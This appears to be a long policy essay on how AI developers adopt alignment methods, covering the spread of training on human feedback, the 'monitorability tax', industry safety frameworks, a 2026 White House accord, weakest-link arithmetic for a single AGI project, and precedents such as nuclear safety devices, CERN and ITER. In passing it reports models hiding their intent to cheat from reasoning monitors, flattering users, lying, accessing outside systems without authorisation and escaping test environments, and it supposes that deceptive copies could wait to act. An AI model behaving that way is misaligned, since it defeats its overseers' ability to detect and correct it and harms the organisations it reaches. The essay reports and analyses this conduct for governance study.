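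OpenAI began trying the method on language models in 2019, and in January 2022 it made models trained this way, called InstructGPT, the default for customers who built on its models. The commercial case was strong. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, training on feedback took less than 2% of the compute used for GPT-3's original training. Scores on some standard language tests fell, which OpenAI called an alignment tax, but it recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Anthropic reported in April 2022 that the training improved its larger models' results on almost all such tests.

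Other companies soon followed. DeepMind described a research chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Meta and Alibaba had both published chat models trained on human preferences by September 2023. The method went from training a simulated robot to being a commercial default in about four and a half years, and developers in both the United States and China were using it less than two years later.

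The method spread without any agreement or regulator requiring it. The papers were public, and researchers took the method with them when they changed employers, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. After ChatGPT, every rival could also see that customers liked the result. This is Christiano's no-tax case, or one even more favorable to adoption, because a developer that refused the method would have had a worse product.

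But companies mostly adopted the part of the 2018 plan that pleased customers. The plan also set out five ways to find out whether a trained system can be trusted: design choices, testing, interpretability (studying a model's internal workings), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Most of these do little to sell a chatbot, and formal verification of a frontier model isn't yet feasible. Raters also reward answers that look good to them even when they aren't good, and GPT-4o's flattery was an extreme result of this.

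### Measures that cost capability

Developers are less likely to adopt alignment methods that make a model worse at something. Moonshot saw a loss of this kind when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The removal isn't an alignment method, because it guards against misuse by users and doesn't make the model more likely to pursue what its developer intends.

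Moonshot's previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so the company could give up 9.5 points and still offer a much better model. A developer whose new model was barely better than its old one would probably find it much harder to accept the same loss.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable is closer to a true alignment method that requires developers to give something up. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat on programming tasks, it still cheated some of the time but stopped revealing its intention. They recommended that developers avoid training the reasoning too directly, even where doing so would improve the model, and called the lost improvement a "monitorability tax".

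Customers can't easily tell whether a developer has accepted this tax, and they don't get a better product when it has. The commercial forces that spread human feedback therefore do very little to spread this method. If the most important alignment methods turn out to be like this one, the history of human feedback is a poor guide to how fast developers will adopt them.

### The deployment problem

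A developer that aligned its own models perfectly would still face risks from other developers' models. In 2022, Karnofsky used the term "deployment problem" for the question of what a company should do when it may be about to build an extremely powerful AI system and knows that others are not far behind. His example is an imaginary company, Magma, which expects to be able to build such a system within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy one. Magma may cause a catastrophe itself if it deploys too early, but a less careful company may cause one if Magma waits too long. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

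In theory, Magma should deploy when waiting is riskier than deploying. But it would have to estimate both risks from poor evidence, and Karnofsky points out that a company could easily persuade itself that its own system is safer. Suppose each of two companies puts the risk from its own system at 10% and the risk from its rival's at 20%. Both would decide to deploy first, though at least one of them must be wrong about which system is safer.

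Karnofsky suggests several other things that Magma could do with its time:

- test its systems and demonstrate any dangers, so that other developers slow down
- make deals with other careful developers, from sharing safety information to a full merger
- share what makes systems safer while protecting its weights and whatever else would help a careless rival
- support monitoring that can find and stop dangerous projects
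- use its own AI, once it has good reason to trust it, to defend against other people's

Karnofsky doubts that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to do enough of this, and some of the deals could break antitrust law. Sharing is difficult even for a well-intentioned company. Companies normally protect whatever makes their products better, but Magma would want its competitors to have its best alignment methods. When a method also makes models more useful, as human feedback does, sharing it strengthens the careless rivals that Magma is worried about.

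### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice through a race to the top, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and then uses market-like forces to induce the rest of the industry to copy it. Competitors can adopt safety techniques once the company has published them. Talented people prefer to work for responsible companies, so rivals have to match the practice to recruit them. Published analyses of risk also help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei distinguishes a race to the top from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

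Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates accept an offer from Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is weak evidence, since it is the recollection of a chief executive who has a stake in the conclusion and names neither the practices nor the companies, and being interested in a practice is not the same as adopting it. The spread of safety frameworks is better documented. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, sixteen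 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. A race to the top may explain some of this, but governments also contributed by organising the summit and asking for the promises.

A race to the top also works only for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see. They can read a published framework, which is fairly easy to produce, but they can't see whether a company trained on its model's reasoning last month, which may not be easy to get right.

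According to Amodei, the race to the top works to some extent from behind, but the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards. He acknowledges that this gives a company that believes in the strategy a reason to stay in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy overall.

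### Cross-testing and embedded evaluators

Companies can also check one another directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models were about as well aligned as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

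An exercise like this helps developers apply methods properly, because another company's tests may catch failures that a developer's own tests miss. But both companies have to agree to it, and testing models after release can't prevent a bad release.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can examine how it trains and monitors its models as well as what it sells. Amodei proposed in the autumn of 2026 that every company should have them, and Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for the others. In November he reported that the evaluators had begun work. They could in principle check the invisible practices that a race to the top misses, but the least careful developers have the least reason to invite them in.

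### The White House Accord

The broadest arrangement among American developers so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI and is President Trump's preferred term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

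| Layer | What it is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
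| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They had reason to act, since, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had recently reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement as calling for controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

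The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed, called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu. The Accord creates no laws or regulations, though it allows for them later, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

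The Accord could help companies apply the alignment methods they already have. An auditor who reports to an independent board committee can tell the directors that a control exists only on paper, which might also make it harder for a company to quietly drop a method when a competitor gets ahead. But each company sets its own minimum standards, and the four layers don't require anyone to use a particular method or accept a particular alignment tax. Two companies could both comply while one monitored its models far more carefully than the other. Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

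### How uneven adoption is

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index covered risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity). Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek Ds, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored higher than a D on existential safety.

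These grades are a year old and predate the Accord. They also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company could be more careful than its grade suggests. Still, they don't look like the result of a race to the top that has improved every company. The three leaders were fairly close together, which fits Amodei's account of companies that compete for the same recruits, but the influence on the other companies seems to have been much weaker.

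Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, four of the five companies with the lowest grades, were also known for open-weight models. If one of those models turns out to be misaligned, its developer can't withdraw it the way OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, because other people already have copies.

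## What changes when only one developer has to adopt an alignment method?

If a single project built all frontier AI, its decision would determine whether those systems used an alignment method. This would remove the risk that one company skips the method and undermines the precautions of the others, but no other developer could make up for a bad decision.

Suppose each of *n* developers independently has a 90% chance of adopting a method. The chance that all of them adopt it is 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1ⁿ.

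| Developers | Chance that all adopt | Chance that at least one adopts |
|---|---|---|
| One, 60% likely to adopt | 60% | 60% |
| One, 90% likely to adopt | 90% | 90% |
| Five, each 90% likely | 59% | 99.999% |
| Ten, each 90% likely | 35% | over 99.99999% |

If the world is safe only when every developer uses the method, one developer with a 60% chance of adopting it is about as safe as five with a 90% chance each. The people running a single project could then be much less careful than the average company without making the world less safe. If one developer using the method is enough to protect everyone, the five companies are safer. The single project has a 40% chance of not adopting the method, while the chance that none of the five companies adopts it is 1 in 100,000.

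The more developers imitate each other, the more they already behave like one developer, and the less a merger would change. Suppose each of five developers is 90% likely to adopt a method. If all five follow the same leader half the time and decide independently the other half, the chance that all five adopt rises from 59% to about 75%, and the chance that at least one does falls from nearly 100% to 95%.

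### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call these two cases weakest-link and best-shot. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) studied them as rules for public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't help provide them. The usual theory assumes that the amount everyone gets is the sum of people's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides, as when anybody's success would win a prize for the whole community.

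Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the idea to computer systems and illustrates it with a walled city. If the city has one wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point. If it has several walls, only the highest one matters. In Varian's model, each agent *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ to maximise

*v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is what a working system is worth to that agent, *c*ᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort, and *P* is the probability that the system works. *F* is the smallest effort anyone makes in the weakest-link case and the largest in the best-shot case.

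In the weakest-link case, effort beyond the least active agent's is wasted, so each agent matches the others up to the level it would find worthwhile. In the best-shot case, one agent does all the work and the rest rely on it. Hirshleifer therefore found that the shortfall in provision is smaller than the usual theory predicts for weakest-link goods and larger for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

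If alignment is a weakest-link problem, the companies' incentives are better than they might seem, since none of them can leave the work to the others. But if every other company makes no effort, the last one has no reason to make any either, so an outcome where they all neglect alignment is as stable as one where they all work on it.

In Varian's model, adding identical agents to a weakest-link system doesn't change its reliability. When effort is more burdensome for some agents than for others, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. On this account, the gain from a merger would come from removing the most reluctant developers. There would be no gain if one of them ended up running the single project.

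Varian also shows that a legal rule can have some of the same effect. If a court sets a standard of care and makes anyone who falls short pay the others' losses, agents have a reason to meet the standard. Liability wouldn't work for a catastrophe that left no court to collect the damages, so someone would need to enforce the standard on AI developers beforehand. Varian's agents also aren't competing for a prize, whereas a frontier developer that puts effort into safety loses ground to its rivals. A single project could avoid that loss.

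### Which case does alignment resemble?

Finding an alignment method is close to a best-shot problem, because if one research group discovers a method and publishes it, everyone can use it, however many other groups failed. Adoption is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least if one misaligned system could do irreparable harm, since every developer would then have to use the method. In theory, the best arrangement would therefore have many groups looking for methods and very few developers needing to adopt them.

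Commenters on Forethought's 2024 essay about a single Western project debated at length how close adoption comes to a true weakest-link problem. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, so that more projects mean more draws, even if none is racing. The commenter thought a bad draw would do more harm than a good draw could undo, because attacking is easier than defending. People die easily and don't come back, threats against a small number of them might be enough to gain control, and engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. The commenter also thought that having an aligned AI three months before somebody else built a misaligned one wouldn't help much, and wanted a few careful draws, with each aligned AI used to improve the odds before the next one.

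Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay with Rose Hadshar, replied that one responsible company might make the others safer too. It could find a scalable solution to alignment and share it, produce convincing evidence that standard training methods lead to AI that seeks power, or show that safe development is commercially viable, which would leave other companies without an excuse. The commenter estimated that the first achievement, if it happened, would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the second 30% and the third 20%.

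Davidson also said he would expect better odds with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. The disagreement is over this comparison. The five projects are certain to fail under a strict weakest-link rule, because three are misaligned, and certain to succeed under a best-shot rule, because two are aligned. The single project has a 40% chance of success under either rule.

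The truth probably lies between these extremes. Cornes (2007) describes "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, of which Hirshleifer's two cases are the limits, and a small step away from the limit makes a surprisingly large difference here. Suppose the careful developers could contain the damage from one careless developer but not from two. With five developers at 90% each, the chance of a safe outcome is then

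0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 92%.

If five developers are each independently 90% likely to adopt the method, and the world can survive one of them failing to, a single project would need to be 92% likely to adopt it to do as well. If all five had to adopt it, the single project would need to be only 59% likely. With ten developers and one survivable failure, it would need to be 74% likely. The case for a single project therefore depends heavily on whether the world could survive even one failure.

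Davidson expected the good done by one responsible developer to far outweigh the harm a careless one could do, given the AI capabilities of the time and those of the next few years. He thought this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design world-ending weapons. His view seems the most plausible, and there are already signs of such a change in cybersecurity, where GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox worked even though the defenders had already written the fixes.

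### From invention to use

A merger would immediately make it easier for developers to share what they know. The commenter on Forethought's essay had become less optimistic that competitors would share. They had seen plenty of published research on interpretability and similar subjects, but much less that a competitor could apply directly to a product. A single project could pool everything its members had kept private.

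Sharing research with people outside the project would probably get harder. Forethought notes that competition gives companies a reason to publish technical safety work, because publishing makes them look more responsible than their rivals. A project without rivals would lose that reason, and a government might classify its research. University researchers would then be trying to improve systems they couldn't read about or test.

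Engineers would have to fit a method to only one family of models instead of repeating the work at every company. The people who knew the models best could do this and carry the results over to the next model. But outside inventors, who already have to guess what would suit a company's models, would know even less about secret ones.

The alignment tax would also fall. A worldwide project would have no lead to protect, so a slow method would require only extra time and computing, which its directors could accept more easily.

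On the other hand, if a single project rejected a method, its inventor would have no other developer to approach. Suppose a new method looks unpromising, and each developer has a 30% chance of trying it. If five developers decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will try it, compared with 30% for a single project. The first trial can also persuade other developers, as ChatGPT did for training from human feedback. If a single project had dismissed that method before anyone used it in a product, there would have been no competitor's success to show that it worked.

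A project could partly make up for this by keeping several approaches going. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends giving each safety research agenda its own team, because it isn't clear which will work. The teams could merge if one agenda looked especially good. They would still depend on the same directors for computing power, so they wouldn't be as independent as separate companies.

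Checking that the developer had applied a method properly would also be harder. Competitors have the knowledge to find each other's mistakes and a motive to publicise them. Forethought expects that with a single project, fewer outsiders would have the technical expertise to expose malpractice. The commenter guessed that fewer than 500 people could verify a technical argument that one family of AI systems was aligned and another wasn't, and that perhaps nobody could. Davidson replied that the rest of the world often defers to a small number of experts, for instance through a regulator. That works as long as some of the experts are independent, but a single project might employ most of them.

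Finally, a developer has to keep using a method when it becomes inconvenient. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project would have a key advantage here, since it could set one list of thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would benefit from ignoring them. Anthropic's safety policy at the time, like OpenAI's, let the company relax its safeguards in response to a less cautious rival. A worldwide project wouldn't need such a clause, though a national one facing a foreign rival might strongly want one.

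Some participants in the debate on Forethought's essay later became less hopeful about competition. One cited the period after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, when several companies deployed models that lied blatantly and customers, including the participant, used them anyway because they were more capable. Another agreed but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. This participant still thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

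That last view fits the arithmetic quite well. With a second developer, an inventor can take a method elsewhere if the first rejects it, and the first developer has a competent critic, but there is only one more adopter to persuade. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of adopting a method, there is an 81% chance that two developers both adopt it, compared with 53% that six all do. Two developers can still race each other, and two governments might race harder than two companies.

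### One flaw in every copy

A method can also fail after everyone has adopted it. Suppose five developers choose five different methods, each with an independent 80% chance of working. There is a 33% chance that all five methods work and a 99.97% chance that at least one does. If they all choose the same method, both chances are 80%.

In the weakest-link case, this kind of uniformity helps, because when failures happen together, more of the possible outcomes have no failure. A single project using one method would have an 80% chance of safety, compared with only 33% for five developers experimenting separately. People usually think of uniformity as a danger because one flaw affects every copy, and it is a danger if one aligned system could protect the world from the others.

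Several developers might end up with nearly identical systems anyway. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to use or adapt that model than to train their own. Those that trained their own would have good reason to copy a method that had worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. And if developers used the first model to help design the next one, the next one might inherit its alignment or its flaws.

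If so, aligned and misaligned systems would rarely exist side by side, and whether the first advanced system was aligned would matter a great deal, however many companies there were. Uniformity could also hide misalignment. A deceptive AI surrounded by different AIs might act too early because it expected another to act first or a new model to replace it. Many copies with the same goals could wait until they were strong enough to succeed, so people would have no minor incident to learn from.

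There are good objections to this. Developers may use similar algorithms but adapt their models to different tasks with different data, and that later training could change how well each model is aligned. Similar systems also don't necessarily cooperate, just as people often don't. And unless AI goes from harmless to competent deception in one jump, warnings don't depend on having varied systems. For example, a weak system might attempt a deception and fail, or researchers might prove that a model is deceptive before it does any harm.

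Uniformity does remove one kind of warning, in which a different AI exposes a misaligned one. A single project could train two families of models by different methods and have each examine the other. But it would have to pay for a second training run, and it would be strongly tempted to use that computing to train one larger model instead. Competing companies provide some of this variety without planning to, although it shrinks as they copy one another.

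### Putting checks inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to replace the missing checks in one version of a single project, where the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The report, which draws partly on interviews with safety and governance experts, discusses how to make this less dangerous but takes no position on whether the government should do it.

The abstract mentions four priorities for the project, but the report sets out three. The project should keep assessing how difficult alignment is, because it might not get a second chance after losing control of an AI more capable than people. Deception and cheating that persisted as models improved would suggest that alignment was hard, while methods that kept working on larger models would suggest it was easier. The project should also preserve the option of abandoning a fast route to AGI, since winning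 the race by building a system it couldn't control would defeat the purpose. Finally, it should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use its advantage without violence and without threatening other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this last aim may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

Seven safety features follow from these priorities:

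| Feature | What it involves | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appears; a protected channel for dissent | Technical staff see dangers first, and new capabilities can appear with little warning |
| Pause protocols | Authority for junior staff to halt a training run; a safety case before each new stage | A model may become dangerous before its training ends |
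| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to forbid major training runs and internal uses | Judging a safety case takes expertise, and leaders can ignore a board that only advises |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to scrutinise safety practices and another to estimate the risk of catastrophe | People who manage a risk may let their goals distort their estimates of it |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises, such as stolen weights or an attempted coup within the project | Developers might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster |
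| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with a treaty, including controls built into chips | Rivals won't trust an agreement to slow down if they can't check it |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI may speed up research and how much authority it may have | AI researchers could outpace the people who supervise them |

Several of these features are meant to replace what competitors or the public would otherwise provide. An employee who disagrees with a company's safety decisions can now leave for another company, but in a single project would have nowhere comparable to go. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a dissent process like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. The employee could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. For emergencies, the report suggests a version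 of CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

The rules on pausing are the strictest part of the design. Any worried member of the technical staff could stop a training run through one designated contact, much as any Toyota assembly-line worker can stop production by pulling a cord. Senior staff would have to approve a longer stop, and the board would have the final say. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use, before pre-training, before later training, before internal use and before any expansion of the model's permissions.

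This arrangement addresses the danger of relying on one decision by dividing it into many smaller ones and making "no" the default. It also depends heavily on who sits on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how much risk they saw. A board of distinguished AI researchers in general could therefore be very different from a board of people who study these risks.

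The board would also find it hard to approve anything. Hastings-Woodhouse thought nobody could yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concluded that a project following these rules would probably have to pause. Supervision is another bottleneck. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so the report recommends a hard limit on the speed-up.

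A government that launched a project to beat China might not accept months of waiting and could change the rules. Forethought argues more generally that a single project's internal checks depend on policy, while competition imposes some checks on companies whether or not they want them. An act of Congress would make the board harder to ignore, but Congress could later amend or repeal that act.

### How one owner fitted safety devices to nuclear weapons

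American nuclear weapons are a test case for how quickly a single owner adopts new safety technology. The US government owns all of them, so engineers who designed a new safety device did not have to persuade competing owners to install it.

One such device is the strong link. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the design and history of these weapons, describes it as a mechanism, such as a motorised switch, that physically isolates the detonation system until the arming system closes it. Designers pair it with a "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire or crash and disables the weapon. The name is confusing in this context because this kind of weak link makes the weapon safer.

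Engineers at Sandia, one of the government's weapons laboratories, designed the first strong links in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). Yet Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The history of nuclear weapon safety devices*, noted that many early weapons still didn't have them. Roughly three decades after the invention, the government still hadn't installed strong links in all its weapons, even though it was their only owner and had full legal power to do so.

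Part of the reason was that many of the older weapons had too little room in their firing systems for a strong link, and engineers were still working on smaller strong links in 1998. Safety also conflicted with performance, because anything that blocks an accidental detonation might also block an intended one. Sandia's designers worked on the premise that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, so a new safety device had to avoid making the weapon less reliable. Strong links therefore had an equivalent of the alignment tax, even though no competing manufacturer could exploit it.

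People also disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 critique, argued that money spent on weapons safety upgrades bought several orders of magnitude less safety than other federal safety spending. The accident record gave this argument some support. Elliott's paper on the safety and control of warheads counts dozens of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. A good record can be a reason not to pay for more safety, whether it comes from sound design or luck.

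Elliott also writes that severe accidents in the 1960s led to several safety features, while most of the systems for controlling who could use the weapons came from political worries, such as the deployment of weapons in potentially unstable countries. The government responded to the accidents by setting stricter requirements for its weapons laboratories, which could then build the requirements into new designs. It adopted safety methods more easily for future weapons than for existing ones, and more readily after something had gone wrong.

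AI developers have the advantage of replacing their models every few months, whereas a warhead can stay in service for decades, so a method that can't be added to an existing model may only have to wait for the next one. The nuclear case is therefore a poor guide to how many years adoption would take. It is still evidence against the assumption that a developer without competitors will adopt safety methods promptly. The nuclear establishment could survive a serious accident, but waiting for one would be a much worse policy with a superintelligence.

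### When other developers remain

If a single project isn't exclusive, the developers outside it still have to adopt the method. Suppose there are five American developers, each 90% likely to adopt it, and two Chinese developers, each 80% likely. The chance that all seven adopt it is 38%. Merging the American companies into one project that is 90% likely to adopt the method raises that chance to 58%. Even a project that was certain to adopt it would raise the chance only to 64%, because the two Chinese developers would still decide for themselves.

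The merger could also change those decisions. If it made the Chinese developers feel they had to race, and each became only 60% likely to adopt, the chance that everyone adopted would fall to 32%. This is lower than before the merger, even though the American side would be more likely to adopt. Forethought's guess that centralising would intensify the race with China therefore matters for adoption as well as for speed.

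A non-exclusive project would need to help outsiders adopt its methods while keeping them from copying its capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project shows one way to separate methods from capabilities. It would sit outside the core project, with looser security, because tools for checking compliance with an agreement are less sensitive than the AI itself and every country gains if others use them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways of monitoring a limit on nuclear tests. If the American project paused because of a dangerous discovery, Hastings-Woodhouse would have it tell China and, ideally, provide evidence that China could verify.

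Alignment methods are hard to share because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to a rival's army. A project might reasonably publish a test that detects deception but withhold a training technique that improves models in general. Other developers would then learn more about the problem than about how to fix it, but publishing the test could still be worthwhile if the evidence persuaded them to slow down.

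Even if every developer adopted an alignment method, that might not be enough to keep people safe. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many people control AGIs that reliably follow orders and can improve themselves. It argues that whoever attacks first would probably win, and that the least scrupulous owner would be the most willing to attack. Alignment in this sense ensures that an AI does what its owner wants, so it doesn't protect others from the owner.

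A reader objected that if the first attack wins, the first developer could also stop everyone else from building AGI, and the danger would never arise. The essay's author answered that stopping everyone might be possible but bloody, so a decent government might put it off until a worse one acted. The author thought a handful of governments with AGI might coexist for a while, as nine nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely. On this view, a project would eventually have to become exclusive, preferably by agreement, however good its alignment methods were.

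## What do CERN, the space station, the genome project and Intelsat show?

Governments have pooled money and staff for large technical projects before. People who want a single AGI project usually cite one of five as a model: CERN, the ITER fusion reactor, the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project, or Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI and that comparing several is more useful than relying on one. These five differ most in how they treated rivals. All of them needed their members to follow some common rules, so they offer evidence on whether a single project makes a method easier to adopt.

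### CERN

Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. They wanted to share the expense of accelerators and keep their physicists from leaving for the United States. Contributions depend on national income, but each member has one vote on the governing council. In 2025, CERN's 25 members paid about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, roughly a fifth of it from Germany. CERN put its own spending on materials for the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest machine, at about 4.3 billion francs.

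CERN never tried to shut out rivals. West Germany helped found it and still opened its own accelerator laboratory, DESY, in Hamburg in 1959. American laboratories competed with CERN for decades and made some of the major discoveries, including the top quark at Fermilab in 1995. CERN now has the world's highest-energy collider largely because the United States stopped funding its own. Congress cancelled the partly built Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, and Fermilab shut down its main collider in 2011.

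Expense might reduce the number of frontier AI developers in the same way, but revenue from a better AI model can fund the next one, whereas a collider earns nothing. CERN's next machine will test its members' patience. According to *CERN's next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe* (Feresin, 2026), the laboratory wants to build a collider far bigger than the present one, with a ring about 90 km long and a price of about 15 billion francs.

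CERN's convention forbids work "for military requirements" and requires CERN to make its results public. Members therefore have little to steal from each other or fight over. CERN did produce one invention of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, but it gave up its rights to the software in 1993. An AGI project could hardly give away its main product in the same way.

CERN writes safety rules that visiting teams must follow on its site, but the rules don't apply in its members' home laboratories. Its handling of a possible catastrophe is more relevant to AI. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. A group made up mostly of CERN's own physicists concluded that there was no danger, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the Earth's history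 without harm. Outside physicists examined the argument and agreed with it. The argument was good, but CERN wanted to run the machine and also chose who would assess its risk. There is no similar natural evidence that AGI would be safe, so a project that assessed itself would be much harder to trust.

### ITER

ITER grew out of a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the present agreement to build an experimental reactor in southern France. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction costs and each of the others pays about 9%. The members must agree unanimously on the most important decisions, and they settle other matters by weighted vote if they can't reach a consensus.

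Each member wanted its own industry to learn how to build fusion reactors, so the members supply most of the parts themselves instead of paying cash and letting the managers buy from the best supplier. They have even split up single components. Europe and South Korea are each making some of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel. When the first sections reached the site, their edges did not match the design closely enough for welding, and repairs took years.

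In 2006, ITER's members expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and start it in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research would start in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039, at an additional cost of €5 billion. There is no official total because the members keep their own accounts for the parts they supply. In 2018, the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, while ITER's managers kept their estimate of about $22 billion. An AGI project that divided its work in this way would probably lose any lead it had.

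The ITER agreement doesn't stop members from building other reactors. China, Japan and South Korea run their own large experiments, and private companies hope to overtake ITER. Fusion power would be very valuable commercially, but it has been so far off that the members have been willing to share what they learn.

ITER has a common safety rule that binds every member. Its agreement requires the project to follow French law on nuclear safety, so a part from India or Russia has to satisfy the French regulator. In early 2022, the regulator refused to let ITER start welding the vessel together until it had answered questions about radiation shielding, the weight of the structure and the badly fitting sections. The seven members, which represent more than half of humanity, had to wait because ITER assembles all the parts on one site, where an independent regulator has the legal power to stop work.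 A single AGI project could copy this arrangement, but only if its host country was willing to let a regulator overrule it.

### The International Space Station

The space station is the usual example of former rivals working together. The United States began planning it in 1984 with Europe, Japan and Canada, partly in response to the Soviet Union's stations. It invited Russia to join in 1993 to save money, to use Russia's long experience and to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. Fifteen governments signed the current agreement in 1998.

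Russia joined the space station project only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Russian space programme was desperate for money. The precedent therefore shows that a defeated rival may join a project. It gives much less reason to hope that the United States and China will merge their AI efforts while both think they can win.

The European Space Agency puts the space station's cost to all partners at about €100 billion, including development, assembly and ten years of operation. NASA alone has been spending roughly $3 billion a year. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps legal control of them. Partners pay their share of the running costs mostly in kind, for example by flying cargo. They try to decide by consensus, and NASA leads when they cannot agree. The agreement limits the station to peaceful purposes, but each partner judges whether a use of its own modules is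 peaceful. The station has had little commercial value.

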